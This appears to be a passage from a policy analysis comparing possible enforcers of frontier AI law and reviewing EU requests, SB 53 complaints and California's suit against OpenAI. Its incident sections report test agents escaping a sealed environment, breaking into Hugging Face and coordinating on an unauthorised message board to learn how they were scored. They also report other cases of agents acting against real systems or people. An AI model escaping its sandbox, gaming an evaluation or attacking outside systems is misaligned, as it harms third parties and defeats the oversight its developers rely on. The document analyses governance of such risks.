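The table compares the main candidates. The last is a private body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| Enforcer | Powers | Expertise | Independence | Staff and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demands information and evaluates models; the Commission can fine and withdraw | Some technical staff, contractors and a scientific panel | Part of the Commission, which also handles trade | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work |
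| State attorney general | Issues subpoenas; sues for penalties and court orders | Strong in litigation, thin in AI | Usually elected; outside federal control | California: more than 5,000 staff, for every area of law |
| New Commerce office | Under the FRONTIER Act, would write rules and license verifiers | Could draw on the department's existing AI testers | The president could dismiss its head | Does not exist yet |
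| NSA | Under S.5061, would receive models and give guidance | Very strong in cybersecurity | Part of the Defense Department | Classified |
| Industry body like FINRA | Could fine or expel members if a law required membership | Could pay industry salaries | Funded by the companies it polices | FINRA: about 4,000 staff and more than $1 billion a year |

The AI Office has the widest powers but few people to use them. Its staff also support European AI companies and work on the rest of the AI Act, so only some of them deal with frontier models. In 2025 it offered contractors about €9 million to build tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

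The office's weak point is its limited independence. The Commission decides on fines, and its members also have to maintain good relations with the US government. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A separate agency with a fixed budget would be easier to shield from such threats, though it would take years to set up.

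State attorneys general are much less exposed to trade disputes. They have also taken on large industries when the federal government had done little. In 1998, 46 states won a settlement from tobacco companies worth about $206 billion over 25 years. But an attorney general usually acts after something has gone wrong and has to hire experts to interpret the evidence. One who plans to run for governor may also favor cases that attract publicity over more important ones.

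An office in the Commerce Department could combine technical staff with national reach. The department already has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement with developers, but Congress gave the center's predecessor no more than $10 million in 2024. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that a bill Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September would also put a permanent AI Safety Board in the department.

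The objection to Commerce is that its main job is to promote American business. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The government also split up the Minerals Management Service, which collected oil royalties and inspected oil rigs, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. An AI office in Commerce would need at least its own budget line and a head with a fixed term.

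The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than any civilian regulator, but it also conducts them. For years it kept secret a Windows flaw that it used for spying. Hackers stole and published the tool that exploited the flaw, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack used that tool to disable computers in British hospitals. The NSA might value a model's ability to find such flaws and be slow to ask developers to remove it. It also can't explain most of its decisions in public. The NSA is better suited to testing models for another agency, which would decide what to do about the results.

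FINRA's strength is that it can raise money by charging its members fees and can pay staff more than civil-service limits allow. It can fine and expel brokers, and firms must join FINRA or a similar body to sell securities to the public. The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

The FINRA model fits frontier AI poorly because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while a frontier AI body might have ten. If five of them paid most of the bills, each could threaten the budget by objecting to an investigation. Even with thousands of members, FINRA's predecessor failed to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market who were keeping their margins wide at customers' expense, the SEC found in 1996. Private enforcers also face constitutional limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

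### Staff, pay and the power to act

An enforcer's workload gives a rough estimate of how many staff it needs. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer with four new or modified models would produce 15 documents a year, so ten such developers would produce 150. If two people spent a week reading each document, the reading would take 300 person-weeks, or about seven full-time staff. Testing all 40 models with teams of ten for four weeks each would require another 37 staff. A contested lawsuit might occupy 15 lawyers and experts for two years.

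On these invented but plausible figures, an office of about 60 people could read every document it receives, test every model and pursue one case at a time. An office of 20 could not do all three, and it would probably drop testing first because the documents would keep arriving.

Recruiting qualified staff may be harder than funding their positions. Most American civil-service salaries are capped just below $200,000, far less than developers pay experienced researchers. Congress could let the office set its own pay, as it did for the SEC in 2002, and recover the cost from developers, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does from the companies it licenses. The pool of qualified people is also small, and they move between government and industry. One contributor to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, has since moved to Cal OES, another to Anthropic and a third to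 OpenAI.

Elsewhere, the bodies that know most about models can seldom compel anyone to act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in the survey any power to act on their findings. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

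Schwab and colleagues also found that four in five of the institutions involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Many of these regulate the companies that use a model, such as banks, but have no authority over the company that trained it. The survey excludes the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models.

A government may deliberately give a testing institute no enforcement powers, because developers may show more to an institute that cannot fine them. Pilots likewise speak more freely to investigators who cannot take away their licences. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but cannot punish anyone, and this works because the Federal Aviation Administration can ground the aircraft. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases in ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems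 or people. It can publish such findings, but no British regulator has a general power to make a frontier developer respond to them.

### What the EU AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, notes that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, which include testing. The Commission confirmed the requests about a week later.

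More than 30 companies received information requests from the European Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among them, but the Commission has not published the full list, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two sets of requests, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the EU's AI Office. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer.

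The Commission has also made its threats more explicit. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and listed recall among its powers. In October the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient.

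It is unclear whether the AI Act covers those incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before their release. Huxiu concludes that this exclusion may leave a model that escapes during internal testing outside the Act, because the provider's duties depend on the model being on the market.

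The Commission could reasonably reply that the duties apply if the escaped agents ran on a further-trained version of a model already on sale in the EU. Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the Commission's guidelines treat all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model. The argument is much weaker for an unreleased model from a new pre-training run. The AI Office therefore needs to learn how the escaped models were trained before it can know whether it has a case.

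By early December the Commission had announced no fine, compulsory evaluation or withdrawal under these powers. Four months is too short a period to conclude much from this. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. The lack of a decision on AI models is only weak evidence that the office is reluctant to act, and it doesn't show that providers comply. It also leaves developers without a ruling on whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models.

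### The complaints that OpenAI broke SB 53

California's law has been in force for longer and has led to at least two public accusations. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards against a model with that rating acting on its own against the company's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. This would be a violation because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

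OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, and that it had no evidence this model did. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The Attorney General has not announced a penalty or a lawsuit over the complaint, and prosecutors normally do not confirm whether they are investigating. The office may have agreed with OpenAI, may still be looking at the evidence, or may have decided that a maximum fine of $1 million did not justify the work. No court is known to have decided any case under SB 53, so the public has no guidance on how closely a developer must follow its own words.

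The dispute also shows that rules a company writes for itself are hard to enforce. In contract law, courts often read an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project. But they tend to give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties, which would favour OpenAI. California could reduce the uncertainty by having the Attorney General publish a short letter when closing such a complaint, as the Federal Trade Commission sometimes does.

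In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, reported in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its new Astra models. This complaint should be easier to resolve than the first, because anyone can check whether a promised document has been published. The harder question is whether the promise was part of the framework that SB 53 makes binding.

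### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Its agents got out onto the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

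METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. The safety test itself caused the harm, because the agents were trying to do well on it.

The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment. OpenAI also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 requires a report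 on loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, so OpenAI may not have had to report any of these events when they happened.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court.

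### California's suit and OpenAI's answer

The complaint's title page cites two California laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance statute, which lets officials go to court to end conditions that endanger the community. The title page does not cite SB 53, but the state might still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another statute.

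The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, after deceptively assuring the public that it had secure sandboxes and robust monitoring. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and, according to Boone, give up any profits from the practices in question.

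OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. He added that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so.

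The first part of that answer is somewhat persuasive, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. It is a weak legal defence, because a prosecutor can sue one offender without suing them all. But it is relevant to fairness, and to whether suing one company is a sensible way to set rules for an industry.

Under the general laws, the state can seek a court order requiring a company to change how it works if a judge finds unfair competition or a nuisance. SB 53 does not offer this remedy; its penalty clause provides for a fine. An order might require OpenAI to keep test agents off the internet or to have a person watch high-risk runs. Disobeying it would be contempt of court. The order would cover testing before release, which most AI laws hardly regulate. It would bind only OpenAI, though other developers would read it closely.

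The case is far from certain to succeed. To win on deception, the state has to identify statements that were likely to mislead people, and OpenAI may answer that phrases like "robust monitoring" are too vague to be false. Nuisance law is even less predictable. California courts used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead from old houses, in a case that took almost two decades. But in 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not extend to the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI can point out that the victim here was another company, and the state will answer that any computer connected to the internet could be next.

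The suit shows that an attorney general without a specialised AI office can bring a case within four months of an incident. No judge has ruled on any of this, so it is not yet known whether such an attorney general can win, or whether a judge can write a workable order about test environments.

The investigation also showed the limits of a subpoena. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company was accused of obstructing the investigation. A state that gets too little has to ask a judge to enforce its subpoena, and officials cannot easily tell what is missing if they do not know what the company has. An enforcer with a standing right of access to a company's logs and staff, like the FRONTIER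 Act's verifiers, would be in a much better position.

On 12 November, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, used the same kind of law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over escaped agents (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to respond to a threat. The groups can therefore argue that they meet it, but the companies will surely contest this.

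At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's suit, which accuses the company of deceptive practices, was the first by a state, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. These cases concern chatbots that allegedly gave dangerous advice, so they will offer little guidance on tests for catastrophic risk. But they show that officials of both parties are willing to act without waiting for Congress.

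### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress can override state laws, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would override those on the same subjects. California, New York and Illinois could then no longer enforce their own frontier AI acts. President Trump sought a similar result without Congress in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

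Supporters of a single national standard argue that developers train one model for the whole country. If Texas required one set of biological tests and California another, every developer would have to run both, and the strictest state would in effect set the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. Filing fifty sets of forms would also be hardest for small companies. So far the problem is mostly hypothetical, because New York and Illinois have largely copied California.

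The alternative is a federal minimum that lets states go further. Its supporters point out that the states acted first and that Congress may be very slow to update a national law. Ziosi presents California's law as an experiment whose results can inform federal policy, and a federal law overriding it would end the experiment early. A federal minimum also protects against an inactive federal enforcer. In 2004 the federal bank regulator exempted national banks from many state laws against predatory lending, and it did little to replace them before the mortgage crisis.

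A second enforcer can matter as much as a stricter rule. If a federal office and a state attorney general each independently caught and punished 30% of violations, a violator's chance of punishment would rise from 30% with one enforcer to 51% with both (1 − 0.7²). In the earlier example of a $600 million gain and a $1.5 billion fine, the fine deterred a violation only if that chance was above 40%, so deterrence would require both enforcers. The real increase would be smaller, since both would often depend on the same whistleblower or report.

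Congress can write a single federal rule and still let states enforce it. The federal law on children's online privacy overrides inconsistent state rules but lets state attorneys general sue under the federal one. They must notify the Federal Trade Commission, which may join the case, and they cannot sue a company while a federal case against it over the same violation is pending. In 2019 New York and the commission together obtained $170 million from Google and YouTube under this law. A frontier AI act built the same way would give developers one set of tests and let states act if the Commerce Department would not. The FRONTIER Act's July text lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, and Congress could add the power to act on them.

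The override would probably not stop California's suit against OpenAI, because the FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws of general application, and the laws against unfair competition and public nuisance apply to every business. OpenAI could still argue that an order telling it how to test models amounts to a state AI rule. A sentence in the bill could settle whether courts may issue such orders. Without one, judges could impose different requirements on developers case by case, creating the patchwork that the override was meant to prevent.

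The FRONTIER Act would require safety frameworks a year after enactment at the earliest. If a federal law ended the state duties on the day the president signed it, large developers would have no legal duty to keep a framework for at least that year. Federal law should override each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

The Senate has not settled the matter. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that talks between Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled in late September, and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Unless Congress acts before the session ends on 3 January, the new Democratic majorities will take up the question, and the states will keep their powers in the meantime.
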